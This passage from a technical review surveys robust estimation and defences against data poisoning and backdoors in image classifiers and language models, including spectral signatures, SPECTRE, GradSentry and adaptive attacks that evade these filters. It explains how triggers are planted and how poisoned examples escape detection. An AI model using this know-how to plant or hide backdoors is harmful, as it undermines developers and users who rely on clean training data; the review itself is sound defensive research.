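Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, turn this ambiguity into a lower bound. Suppose one good group makes up 80 per cent of the data, another makes up 5 per cent, and the other 15 per cent are outliers. The outliers can form three exact copies of the small group in other places. There are now four clusters of 5 per cent each, and nothing in their shape or size shows which is genuine. A method that must not miss the genuine group has to report all four,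 plus the large one. In general, a list that is certain to include k good groups needs at least about

k + ε/w

entries, where ε is the contamination fraction and w is the share of the smallest good group. Their algorithm comes close to this length when the good groups are well separated, but somebody still has to decide which entries are real.

### Evidence from outside the measurements

The source of the flagged points is often the easiest thing to check. If ten sources supply equal amounts of data and flags are unrelated to source, each source should account for about two of 20 flagged points, and the chance that any one accounts for ten or more is below one in 10,000. A concentration like this shows that the points have something in common, but not that they are wrong, since a hospital that treats unusual patients will also supply unusual records.

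Time of arrival can help distinguish these explanations. If the strange values begin on the day of a software update and stop when someone reverses it, a fault is the likely cause. The Philips engineers had this kind of evidence, because the deviating parts came from one continuous stretch of production. A group that appears over several years and in many unrelated sources is more likely to be genuine, unless an attacker has spread it out.

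A trusted sample gives more direct evidence of whether a suspicious cluster is genuine. Suppose the cluster makes up 5 per cent of the data, and the analyst verifies k new observations drawn at random from the population. If the cluster is genuine and has the same share in the population, the chance that none of the new observations belongs to it is 0.95ᵏ, which falls below 5 per cent at k = 59. For a cluster of 1 per cent, it takes 299 observations. The trusted sample must be drawn at random from the whole population, because if the analyst verifies only typical cases, the cluster will be missing even if it is genuine.

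If no such evidence is available, the analyst can report the results with and without the cluster.

### When most of the data may be bad

When corrupted clusters may make up half of the data or more, no single answer is safe, because the bad half can be a displaced copy of the good half. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study this case in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. They use list-decodable estimation, in which the output is a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate.

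The list can be short because each plausible answer needs enough data to support it. Let α = 1 − ε be the share of good data. For normal data with known covariance, a candidate centre is plausible only if a normal distribution around it, scaled down to a total weight of α, fits within the distribution of the observed data. If the candidates are far apart, at least half of each scaled-down distribution lies in a region where it is higher than all the others. These regions do not overlap, so m candidates account for at least αm/2 of the data. Since this share cannot exceed 1, m is at most 2/α. With 20 per cent good data, there are at most ten such candidates, and at least five are needed if the data form five equal clusters.

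Charikar and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for data whose variance is at most σ² in every direction. It returns a list of estimates, one of which lies within σ/√α of the true mean, up to logarithmic factors, where α is the fraction of good data. If 20 per cent of the data are good, σ/√α is about 2.2σ. The bound does not grow with the number of variables.

A few trusted observations can then pick out the right answer from the candidates produced by the untrusted data. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model and note that choosing among m answers should take only about log m trusted points. Suppose there are 1,000 uncorrelated variables with variance 1, and two candidate means lie 4 units apart, one of them correct. The analyst projects four trusted points onto the line through the candidates and chooses the candidate nearer to their average. The chance of a wrong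 choice is about 3 in 100,000. The mean of the four trusted points, used as the estimate itself, would typically be off by about 16 units.

Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can contain a more accurate answer. For normal data with known covariance, guaranteeing an error of at most η requires a list of about

L = exp( C log²(1/α) / η² )

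entries, where C is an unknown constant, and about log L / η² trusted points are enough to choose from it. Neither number depends on the number of variables. If C were 1 and a quarter of the data were good, an error of half a standard deviation would take about 2,200 entries and 31 trusted points. An error of a tenth would take more than 10⁸³ entries, so high accuracy is out of reach in practice.

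Regression is easier when we know which observations share a source. Without this information, known algorithms for list-decodable linear regression need exponentially more data as the share of good data shrinks. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments*, assume instead that the data come in batches of n observations. A share α of the batches is entirely clean and follows one regression model, while the rest may contain anything.

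For standardised predictors, the average of predictor times outcome within a clean batch estimates the regression coefficients. The algorithm computes this average for every batch and uses the results to make a list of candidate coefficient vectors. It then subtracts each candidate's predictions from the outcomes and repeats the process on the residuals. Each round at least halves the best candidate's error, until noise limits the accuracy. Between rounds, the algorithm removes candidates that too few batches support, because the list would otherwise multiply.

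The final list has on the order of 1/α entries. For any fixed δ > 0, batches of order α^(−δ) are large enough, and the best entry has an error of order

σα^(−δ/2) / √n

where σ is now the standard deviation of the regression noise. An earlier algorithm from 2023 needed batches of order 1/α. If 1 per cent of the sources are good, that means about 100 observations from each, compared with about 10 for the new algorithm with δ = 1/2, ignoring constants. In exchange, the new algorithm needs predictors with well-behaved higher moments, and the number of batches it requires grows like a power of the number of variables that increases as δ shrinks.

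## Cleaning a training set that may be poisoned

Poisoned examples are harder to identify when the data are images or text for training a neural network, because they seldom look unusual in their raw form. Most defences therefore train a network on the suspect data first. They then look for outliers among its representations, the vectors it computes internally for each example, delete the examples that produced them, and train again.

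### Why representations can reveal a trigger

Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose these numbers run from 0 to 1, and an attacker marks 5 per cent of a class by shifting the three values of one pixel by 0.5. The shift adds a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 3 × 0.5², or about 0.04. If each number has a standard deviation of 0.25, the images have a total variance of 192, and differences in brightness could easily account for a quarter of that. A search for the direction of largest variance would then find brightness instead of the attacker's mark.

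Text has the same problem when the trigger consists of ordinary words or a style of writing. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION, a defence that removes words that make a sentence less probable, against four kinds of trigger on four question-answering datasets. The backdoor still worked more than 80 per cent of the time in 11 of the 16 combinations.

In a typical attack, someone adds a mark, called the trigger, to pictures of trucks and labels them as deer. These pictures otherwise look like the correctly labelled trucks, so the trigger is the only feature that predicts the false label across all of them. Training amplifies the trigger because a network that learns to rely on it responds to it strongly. This response shifts the representations of all the poisoned images in a common direction, which adds variance in that direction, as it does for any displaced cluster.

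In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added pictures of cars to the "cat" class of a training set, each marked with a single brown pixel. They then computed singular values, which measure how much the representations of a class vary along successive perpendicular directions. For cats alone, the two largest were 1,017 and 892. With the poisoned cars added, the three largest were 1,884, 1,031 and 914. The second and third are close to the original two, so the cars seem to have created a new direction of variation that was stronger than any natural one among the cats.

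### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for poisoned examples as a separate cluster within a class:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the output of the last hidden layer.
3. Group these vectors by label, and reduce each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which re-expresses the data in terms of a few statistically independent components.
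4. Split each group in two with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
5. Decide whether either half is poisoned, and delete or relabel it.

The fifth step is necessary because k-means splits even a clean class in two. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to decide whether a class is poisoned. The simplest uses the relative size of the two clusters. Clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while a class with 15 per cent poison usually split 85 to 15. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other one. The score ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so no cutoff separates them perfectly.

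The most reliable test requires an extra training run. It trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses that network to classify the excluded examples. Most should get their training label back if the cluster is clean, or the label of the class they came from if it is poisoned. Chen and colleagues divide the number of examples that keep their training label by the number that get the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

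The table shows how well the clusters matched the poisoned examples. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that a method flags, and precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

| Data that the method clustered | Poisoned share | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, activations | 10% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
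| Handwritten digits, raw pixels | 10% | 58.6% | 15.8% |
| Handwritten digits, raw pixels | 33% | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Traffic signs, activations | 15% and 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews, activations | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The method still worked when a class had natural subgroups. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with three other digits, accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent. They attribute this to the network having to distinguish 7s and 8s from 4s, but not from each other, because they shared a label.

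Giving the flagged examples their true labels and continuing training repaired a digit classifier trained with 33 per cent poison. The error rate on a mixture of clean and triggered test images fell from 31–35 per cent, depending on the class, to at most 1.6 per cent. This took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset when training from scratch.

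These attacks used large amounts of poison and easily visible triggers. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean representations do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores could not distinguish clean sets of images from sets that also contained triggered ones, and many clean sets scored higher. This test was harder than the original because its triggers exploited weaknesses in normally trained networks, which had never seen the triggers paired with false labels.

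### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues replace clustering with a single direction:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each class, collect the representations from one of the later layers and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction in which they vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
5. Delete the highest-scoring examples in each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples that the analyst expects.
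6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The factor of 1.5 allows for some clean examples scoring higher than poisoned ones. As a result, at least a third of the deleted examples are clean, even in the poisoned class. The analyst doesn't know which class is poisoned, so the method deletes the same number from each of the ten. If the limit is 500 poisoned images, it deletes 7,500 of the 50,500 images in the training set, and at least 7,000 of them are clean.

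The method works when the poison lies far enough from the clean data. Suppose the variance of each group is at most σ² in every direction, and the poison makes up a fraction ε of the class. Tran and colleagues prove that a cutoff along the top direction separates nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean examples if the distance between the two means is at least

σ√(6/ε)

This is about 8σ at 10 per cent poison, 11σ at 5 per cent and 24σ at 1 per cent. The constant could be improved, but the formula shows why smaller amounts of poison are harder to find.

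The tests covered 18 combinations of classes and triggers on CIFAR-10, each with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. Before cleaning, the trigger worked on 74 to 99.9 per cent of test images. With 500 poisoned images, the method missed at most seven. In 13 of the 18 cases with 250, it missed at most one, but in the worst case it missed 57. After retraining, the networks put triggered images in the attacker's class at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a network trained on clean data did. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92 and slightly over 93 per cent, so losing thousands of clean images did little visible harm.

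The worst case also had the weakest backdoor before cleaning, with the trigger working on 74 per cent of test images. This makes sense, because a network that has only partly learned the trigger gives the poisoned images a weaker common direction. The 57 poisoned images that remained were too few to plant the backdoor again, and after retraining the trigger worked on only 2 per cent of test images.

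### SPECTRE and the choice of scale

Three years later, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, tested spectral signatures against a wider range of attacks on the same dataset and found that the method often failed. Clean images also differ greatly from one another in some directions, so the direction in which a class varies most may be unrelated to the poison.

Suppose the clean representations have a variance of 25 along one axis and 1 along another. Poison with the same spread makes up 5 per cent of the data and is shifted by 4 along the second axis, which raises the overall variance there to 1.76. The direction of greatest variance then depends on how the analyst rescales the data beforehand.

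| Covariance used for rescaling | Variance on the first axis | Variance on the second axis | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 1.76 | First axis, no poison |
| Ordinary, from all the data | 1 | 1 | None stands out |
| Robust, close to that of the clean data | 1 | 1.76 | Second axis, where the poison lies |

As with any cluster, ordinary rescaling hides the extra variance, so only overall distance from the centre can distinguish the poisoned points. In 50 dimensions, their squared distances would average about 8 more than those of the clean points, but the clean squared distances have a standard deviation of about 10.

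SPECTRE estimates the clean covariance robustly. For the suspect class, it works as follows:

1. Project the representations onto the k directions in which they vary most.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data with a robust filter.
3. Rescale all the points with these estimates.
4. Score every point, delete 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples, and retrain.

SPECTRE first reduces the representations from 4,096 dimensions to k, because each class has only 5,000 images, far fewer than a robust covariance estimate needs in the full space. A small k may leave out the direction of the poison, and a large k makes the estimate unreliable. With k fixed at 20, SPECTRE missed all the poison in at least one experiment, and with k fixed at 100 it missed 96 per cent in one. Hayase and colleagues instead try many values of k. For each value, they rescale the data by the covariance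 of the points SPECTRE would keep, and they choose the k that gives the highest average score. This removed 98 per cent of the poison on average and 87 per cent in the worst case. Comparing the same average across classes also identified the attacker's target class in every experiment where the backdoor worked more than a third of the time.

The score in the fourth step has to cope with poison that lies along one direction or several. If h is a rescaled point and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the rescaled points, the score is

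hᵀQh / tr(Q), where Q = exp( α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1) )

tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q, and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. With α = 0, the score is the squared distance from the centre divided by k. As α grows, the directions with the most excess variance contribute more to the score, until only the top one matters. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In one test with 500 poisoned images, this removed all of them, while scoring by the top direction alone missed 118.

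The table shows how often the trigger still worked after cleaning and retraining.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 82% | 0.4% | 0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 90% | 88% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 84% | 83% | 0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 96% | 97% | 0% |
| Wave pattern | 250 | 96% | 93% | 97% | 0.1% |

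In the three-pixel case, the poisoned images form three groups, each with a different marked pixel. In the earlier examples, splitting outliers into several clusters made them easier to find with robust distances. Here it makes them harder to find with spectral signatures, because no single direction contains all the poison.

SPECTRE's performance also depended on how it rescaled the data. Against an attack that used 125 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, it removed none of the poisoned images without rescaling, 51 with ordinary rescaling and 124 with robust rescaling. In three attacks that used only correctly labelled pictures of deer, SPECTRE found all 62 poisoned images, while spectral signatures found none.

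The comparison is somewhat unfair to activation clustering. Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster to search, but then deleted only a random sample from it, capped at 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples. The original method would have deleted the whole cluster.

With 125 poisoned images, the backdoor worked more often after the two older defences than with no defence. The defences raised the poison's share of the class by deleting clean images, but only from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent even if all 188 deleted images were clean. Differences between training runs may explain much of the increase in the backdoor's success.

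With 250 poisoned images, spectral signatures did far better in the tests by Tran and colleagues than in these tests, although both used CIFAR-10, the same type of network, and triggers that included single pixels. The detection rate therefore depends on the particular classes and triggers as much as on the method.

SPECTRE has also failed in tests by other researchers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on distilled data, in which a small set of synthetic examples replaces a large training set. SPECTRE could not separate poisoned from clean examples on CIFAR-10, and its results varied so much between datasets that the paper called it unreliable against the attack it tested.

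### Sever

Sever, which Ilias Diakonikolas, Jerry Li and others published in 2018, applies the filter to gradients instead of representations. An example's gradient shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the loss on that example. Sever fits the model, computes every example's gradient, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and deletes the examples whose gradients lie far out along it. It repeats these steps on the remaining examples until the variation is no longer suspiciously large.

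This works because the gradients add up to zero at the best fit. If 5 per cent of the examples are bad and shift the fit away from where the good ones would put it, the sum of the bad gradients must be equal and opposite to the sum of the good ones. The average bad gradient is then 19 times as long as the average good one, and the bad gradients share a direction.

Sever is designed for poison that makes a model less accurate overall. Tran and colleagues tried techniques from this line of work on backdoors and report that they could not reliably detect the poisoned examples, but they give no detection rates. This is likely because a large network can fit the poisoned examples as well as the clean ones. Once it has learned the trigger, its loss and gradients on the poisoned examples are close to zero.

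### Poisoned code

The image experiments all use a trigger, but an attacker can also poison data without one. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) studied models that turn a written description into Python code. Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary description with insecure code that does the same job as the secure version. Improta fine-tuned three models on about 1,200 examples, of which 0 to 20 per cent were poisoned, then tried to find the poisoned ones.

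The spectral signatures method did poorly. Its best result was on the CodeT5+ model with 20 per cent of the training data poisoned, where it caught a quarter of the poisoned examples and half of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Judging from the figures, it flagged about 10 per cent of the data in almost every setting, so with 20 per cent poisoned, even a perfect ranking would have caught only half of the poisoned examples.

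Flagging 10 per cent of the data at random catches 10 per cent of the poison on average. On CodeT5+ with 5 per cent poison, spectral signatures caught 28 per cent of it, so the method's scores carried some information. On CodeBERT, an older model, it caught only about 5 of 240 poisoned examples at the highest share of poison, while random flagging would have caught about 24. The insecure code was apparently more typical than the secure code in the one direction the method examined.

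Activation clustering reached an F1 of at most 0.40. On clean data, it flagged between 1 and 61 per cent of the examples, depending on the model and the clustering method.

The best results came from Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns without using the model. When 5 per cent of the examples were poisoned, it caught 35 of the 60 poisoned ones and flagged 80 clean ones. When 20 per cent were poisoned, it caught 149 of 240 and flagged 38 clean ones. Semgrep has an advantage here because it searches directly for the kind of harm the attacker wants to cause, but it can find only the patterns in its rules.

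### GradSentry

GradSentry, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, also uses gradients but avoids Sever's problem by computing them before fine-tuning, when the poison is still new to the model. It uses the gradient for the final layer, which converts the model's internal vectors into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. This gradient is a large matrix, and the method measures how many directions it spreads over:

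1. Compute the gradient for one example, and keep an eighth of its rows and an eighth of its columns.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values and divide each by their sum, which gives shares p₁ to p₁₆.
3. Compute the score −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.
4. Once every example has a score, draw a smooth curve of the scores and delete the examples above the lowest point between the two peaks. If there are no two clear peaks, use a cutoff of 0.7.

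The score is 0 if only one singular value is nonzero, 0.5 if four are nonzero and equal, and 1 if all 16 are equal. Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned examples score higher because the model has to learn from them both to answer the question and to react to the trigger.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model, on four question-answering datasets in which 10 per cent of the examples were poisoned. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. The backdoor worked between 50 and 99.5 per cent of the time before cleaning and never afterwards. Recall stayed at 100 per cent when the share of poisoned examples varied from 1 to 90 per cent.

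The number of false removals varied more. The next table compares GradSentry with two clustering-based filters, CUBE and GraCeFul, on the hardest dataset. The triggers are rare words, and the counts of clean examples follow from the published recall, F1 and accuracy.

| Filter | Poisoned examples missed, out of 340 | Clean examples deleted | Deletions when all 3,401 examples were clean |
|---|---|---|---|
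| CUBE | 0 | about 620 | about 700 |
| GraCeFul | 39 | 0 | about 1,620 |
| GradSentry | 0 | about 270 | about 360 |

GraCeFul removed no clean examples when the data were poisoned, but deleted nearly half of the data when none were. An analyst who saw only the first result would badly underestimate how much clean data it would delete in routine use. On the other three datasets, GradSentry deleted less than 1 per cent of the examples when all were clean.

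The backdoor also never worked after GraCeFul cleaned this dataset, even though the method missed 39 poisoned examples. Removing every poisoned example was therefore not necessary here.

The tests probably favour GradSentry because every poisoned answer ends by telling the reader to click on a malicious link, which has nothing to do with the question. The gradient for the final layer is a sum with one term for each word, and words to which the model assigns a low probability contribute larger terms. An improbable phrase at the end of an answer could therefore raise the score whether or not there is a trigger. The insecure code in Improta's study contains no such phrase, and nobody has shown that GradSentry would find it.

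### Crowdsourced fine-tuning data

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested filters on poisoned examples that look like ordinary mathematics exercises but are designed to make the fine-tuned model more likely to reveal questions that other people contributed. When 100 of the 5,140 examples were poisoned, the share of other contributors' questions that one model reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.4 to 8.4 per cent.

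Three detectors of unusual text were each run on the instructions, the responses and the two together, and set to flag 2 per cent of the texts. Five of the nine combinations caught no poison. The best, run on the responses alone, caught 39 per cent of the poison, and 37 per cent of the texts it flagged were poisoned, for an F1 of 0.378. A language model that judged the quality and safety of each example caught 4 per cent of the poison.

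One detector had a recall of 40 per cent on instructions but a precision of 2 per cent. The test removed duplicate texts first, and the attack reuses its instructions, so the 100 poisoned examples probably contained only a handful of distinct instructions. Catching two out of five would give a recall of 40 per cent. Counting repeated instructions before removing duplicates might have been a better way to find the poisoned examples.

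None of these filters used the gradients or representations of the model that Furukawa and Oprea were fine-tuning. Their results are strong evidence against screening the text alone, but they don't show how well SPECTRE or GradSentry would have worked.

### How to read detection figures

A method that flags a fixed share of the data will flag examples whether or not any are poisoned. Jhuma and Faisal (2025), in *From Theory to Practice*, applied spectral signatures to 50,285 tweets about a respiratory virus after altering some of them. The method flagged 873 tweets, which they took as evidence that it had isolated poisoned examples. But they set the cutoff to flag roughly the top 2 per cent, so the method would have flagged about as many tweets in a clean dataset.

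The next table shows the best case for such a rule, in which every poisoned example scores higher than every clean one. The analyst has 5,000 examples, expects 250 to be poisoned and deletes the 375 with the highest scores.

| Poisoned examples | Recall | Precision | Clean examples deleted | Poison left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 0% | 375 | 0 |
| 50 | 100% | 13% | 325 | 0 |
| 250 | 100% | 67% | 125 | 0 |
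| 500 | 75% | 100% | 0 | 125 |

Random deletion would have a recall of 7.5 per cent in each of the last three rows. The experiments with spectral signatures and SPECTRE correspond to the third row, because the researchers based the number of deletions on the amount of poison they had added, which an analyst in practice has to guess.

Recall is of little use without precision. When Zhao and colleagues applied their score to some of the model's middle layers, recall was 100 per cent and F1 was 18.18 per cent. A filter that flags every example would get the same F1 when 10 per cent of them are poisoned.

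Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a useless filter look good. When 5 per cent of the data are poisoned, a filter that flags nothing is 95 per cent accurate. In Improta's study, it would have been more accurate than both Semgrep and spectral signatures at that poisoning rate.

Removing clean examples may do harm that doesn't show up in a model's overall accuracy. On one of the question-answering datasets, CUBE deleted about a third of the clean examples, and the model's accuracy fell only from 63 to 61 per cent. Since the deleted examples may come mainly from a genuine minority, an analyst should check which examples a filter deletes as well as how many.

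The number of poisoned examples left after cleaning is often more informative than the percentage. In the single-pixel experiments by Hayase and colleagues, the backdoor stopped working below about 64 poisoned images. Removing 99 per cent of the poison would leave 5 images out of 500, which would be harmless there, but 500 out of 50,000, which is well above that threshold. The distinction is important for language models because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor hardly grows with the size of the dataset.

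Even a few missed examples can matter if training never stops. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) studied models that learn from many users' devices in repeated rounds. With at most 3 per cent of the participants malicious in any round, every existing defence tested slowed the backdoor, SPECTRE the most. But each let a little poison through in every round, and by the end of 12,000 rounds the trigger worked almost every time.

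The remedy uses two models. The first trains continuously on all the data, and the system accepts its prediction unless it predicts the class that the attacker is targeting. In that case, a second model, trained only on filtered data and stopped early, makes the final decision. The system retrains this second model from scratch whenever the data for that class change. Stopping early helps only if the filter has first made poisoned data rare. Without a filter, the network learned its main task before the backdoor when 3 per cent of participants were malicious, but learned the backdoor first when 25 per cent were.

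## Checking whether the cleaned data protect the model

Filters work best against poisoned text that was not designed to evade them. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of data poisoning in language models, a standard text-quality classifier rated every poisoned document as low quality, but the study made no attempt to disguise them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that inserting text into ordinary web pages did not seem to affect how quality filters rated the pages. The paper estimates that about 0.13 per cent of the insertions would reach the finished training data.

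The proofs for robust estimators cover every attacker that the contamination model allows, which under adaptive contamination includes one who has seen all the good data. Experiments test only the attacks that somebody tried, so if a filter has only experimental support, the experiments need to include attackers who know how it works.

### Five filters against clustered poison

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, ran such a test on linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and could add poisoned points equal in number to 3 per cent of the clean data. The defender removed the most anomalous 5 per cent of each class from the combined data and trained on the rest.

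The defender therefore deleted more points than the attacker added. On the Enron dataset of 4,137 emails, the defender deleted about 213 emails and the attacker added 124. Even so, the attack raised the spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent, and it raised the error rate on IMDB film reviews from 12 to 29 per cent. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the same defences.

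They tested five scoring rules, and placing the poisoned points close together weakens three of them.

| Rule | Points it deletes | Does grouping weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Yes, because members of a group are one another's neighbours |
| Training loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Yes, because fitting one member of a group fits them all |
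| Singular vectors | Those far outside the directions that contain most of the variation | Yes, because the group influences which directions these are |
| Distance to class centre | Those far from the mean of their class | No, because 3 per cent of the data cannot move the mean far |
| Slab | Those far from their class mean along the line between the two means | No, for the same reason |

The first three rules fail through masking. The attacks also got past the two rules based on class means, but by placing harmful points within the permitted distance.

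Koh and colleagues prove that, for support vector machines and logistic regression with two classes, an attacker can move the model as far with grouped points as with scattered ones. The result assumes that the defender discards everything outside a fixed region and then minimises the average training loss, with the usual penalty on large weights. It also assumes that the region is convex within each class, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points in that class. If m poisoned points inside the region can produce a certain model, then at most m points at two locations, one in each class, can produce the same model.

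The theorem allows fractional copies of a point, which hardly matters in a large dataset. It also assumes a fixed region, which matters more because real filters calculate the region from data that include the poisoned points. Koh and colleagues argue that the region tends to move towards the group, which would help the attacker, but they do not prove this. The theorem also doesn't cover deep networks.

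For these linear models, two tight clusters can do as much damage as any other arrangement. Deleting exact duplicates is not enough, because near-copies have almost the same effect. Stronger regularisation, the penalty on large weights, can increase the damage because it leaves the model less able to fit the few poisoned points, so they keep affecting its weights.

### Poison that does not separate in representations

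Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all assume that a network's representations separate poisoned examples from clean ones. This happens when the trigger alone predicts the false label. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can avoid this condition. Its two adaptive attacks make the network rely on both the trigger and the image's ordinary content, which mixes the poisoned representations with the clean ones.

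They compared these attacks with six ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, using 150 images to plant each backdoor. SCAn is another method that looks for two groups within a class. Where the table gives two figures for the adaptive attacks, the two attacks are always in the same order.

| Defence | Poison removed, ordinary attacks | Poison removed, adaptive attacks | Trigger success after retraining, ordinary | Trigger success after retraining, adaptive |
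|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13%, 10% | 1–96% | 62%, 93% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0%, 0% | 1–95% | 76%, 98% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0%, 0% | 0.5–88% | 78%, 98% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7%, 0% | 1–8% | 69%, 95% |

SPECTRE's row shows how misleading a test without adaptive attacks can be. SPECTRE looks almost perfect against the six ordinary attacks but is nearly useless against the two adaptive ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal the problem either, since it stayed between 91 and 92 per cent in all the adaptive cases.

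Evading the filters made one of the two attacks less effective. When no defence was used, its trigger worked on 76.5 per cent of images, compared with 89 per cent for the ordinary attack on which it was based. Both attacks became easier to detect as the number of poisoned images approached 1,000. But using few poisoned images was not enough to hide them, since SPECTRE still removed 84 per cent of them when an ordinary attack used only 50.

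The representations still contained some information about the poison. When Qi and colleagues used the true labels of which examples were poisoned to fit the best linear boundary between poisoned and clean examples, the two groups differed slightly. A better filter might exploit that difference, but a defender does not have those labels.

### Newer filters and the patterns they assume

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studies attacks without a trigger, which aim to make a network misclassify one chosen image. Only 8 per cent of 500 poisoned images were responsible for the attack's success when the network trained from scratch, compared with about 90 per cent when only its last layer was retrained. The effective images had gradients unlike those of the rest of their class and unlike one another's. Yang and colleagues therefore propose deleting examples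 whose gradients are isolated. They report that this defeats several leading attacks with only a slight loss of accuracy.

A filter for isolated examples could miss a tight group of corrupted ones, as the nearest-neighbour rule did in the tests by Koh and colleagues. Activation clustering looks for such groups instead.

Training loss is ambiguous in the same way, because whether to delete examples with high or low loss depends on the attack. The rule in Koh's comparison deletes those with high loss. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) instead treats low loss as the sign of poison, because networks usually learn a backdoor more easily than the real task. Its method deliberately trains a strongly backdoored model, uses it to identify the poisoned examples, and then trains a clean model on the rest.

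*TraceGuard* (2026) filters collections of captioned images by combining several rankings and looking for patterns that the suspicious examples share. It does not need to know how much of the data is poisoned, and it suppressed a variety of attacks in tests with 19 configurations. The paper lists adaptive attacks and false positives on clean data among its remaining limits. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tests six data-level defences and concludes that poisoning can survive this kind of defence. Its tests include a setting in which the defender knows exactly how the attack works and what it is for.

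*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) examines how many examples a defender needs to learn a backdoor's trigger, which consists of one to ten strings that must all appear in a prompt. A defender with correctly labelled examples typically needs about as many as the attacker needed to plant the backdoor. The attacker never needed more than the defender, and the two numbers were at most one step apart on a grid from 30 to 10,000 examples. These backdoors are therefore not hidden in the way that a cryptographic key is, and the difficulty for the defender is getting correct labels.

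### Poison aimed at a natural subgroup

An attacker can also target a group that already exists in the data, such as a topic, dialect or type of request. This attack needs no artificial trigger, and the poisoned examples may look like ordinary members of the group. A filter that finds them may also delete genuine members.

Suppose a model makes errors on 5 per cent of inputs, and poisoned training data then make it fail on every input from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the total. The overall error rate rises only to 5.95 per cent. In a test with 1,000 inputs, that is about ten extra errors, while chance typically moves the count by about seven. An evaluator who checks only the overall error rate could easily miss the complete failure on the group.

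*Localize-and-Detect* tests a way to find such poison by examining the model instead of the data. In its main experiments, each model learned from 1,000 ordinary examples of 20 tasks and from 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples of another task. The poisoned answers all contained content chosen by the attacker. The audit compares the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

1. Give both models the same text from each of 141 candidate tasks, and measure how much their probabilities for the next token differ. Keep the three tasks with the largest differences.
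2. Sample answers to those tasks from both models. Report poisoning if some new word or phrase appears in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

The second step is necessary because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions. Across 216 poisoned models, the audit's detection score rose with the strength of the attack, and the audit raised few false alarms on clean models. It can only find tasks on the auditor's list, and a bias that never repeats its wording would be harder to catch. It also requires a trustworthy base model, because poison that both models share will not show up as a difference.

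### Why a bound on average error is not enough

If a share q of inputs contains a trigger, a model's average error is

R = (1 − q)R₀ + qR₁

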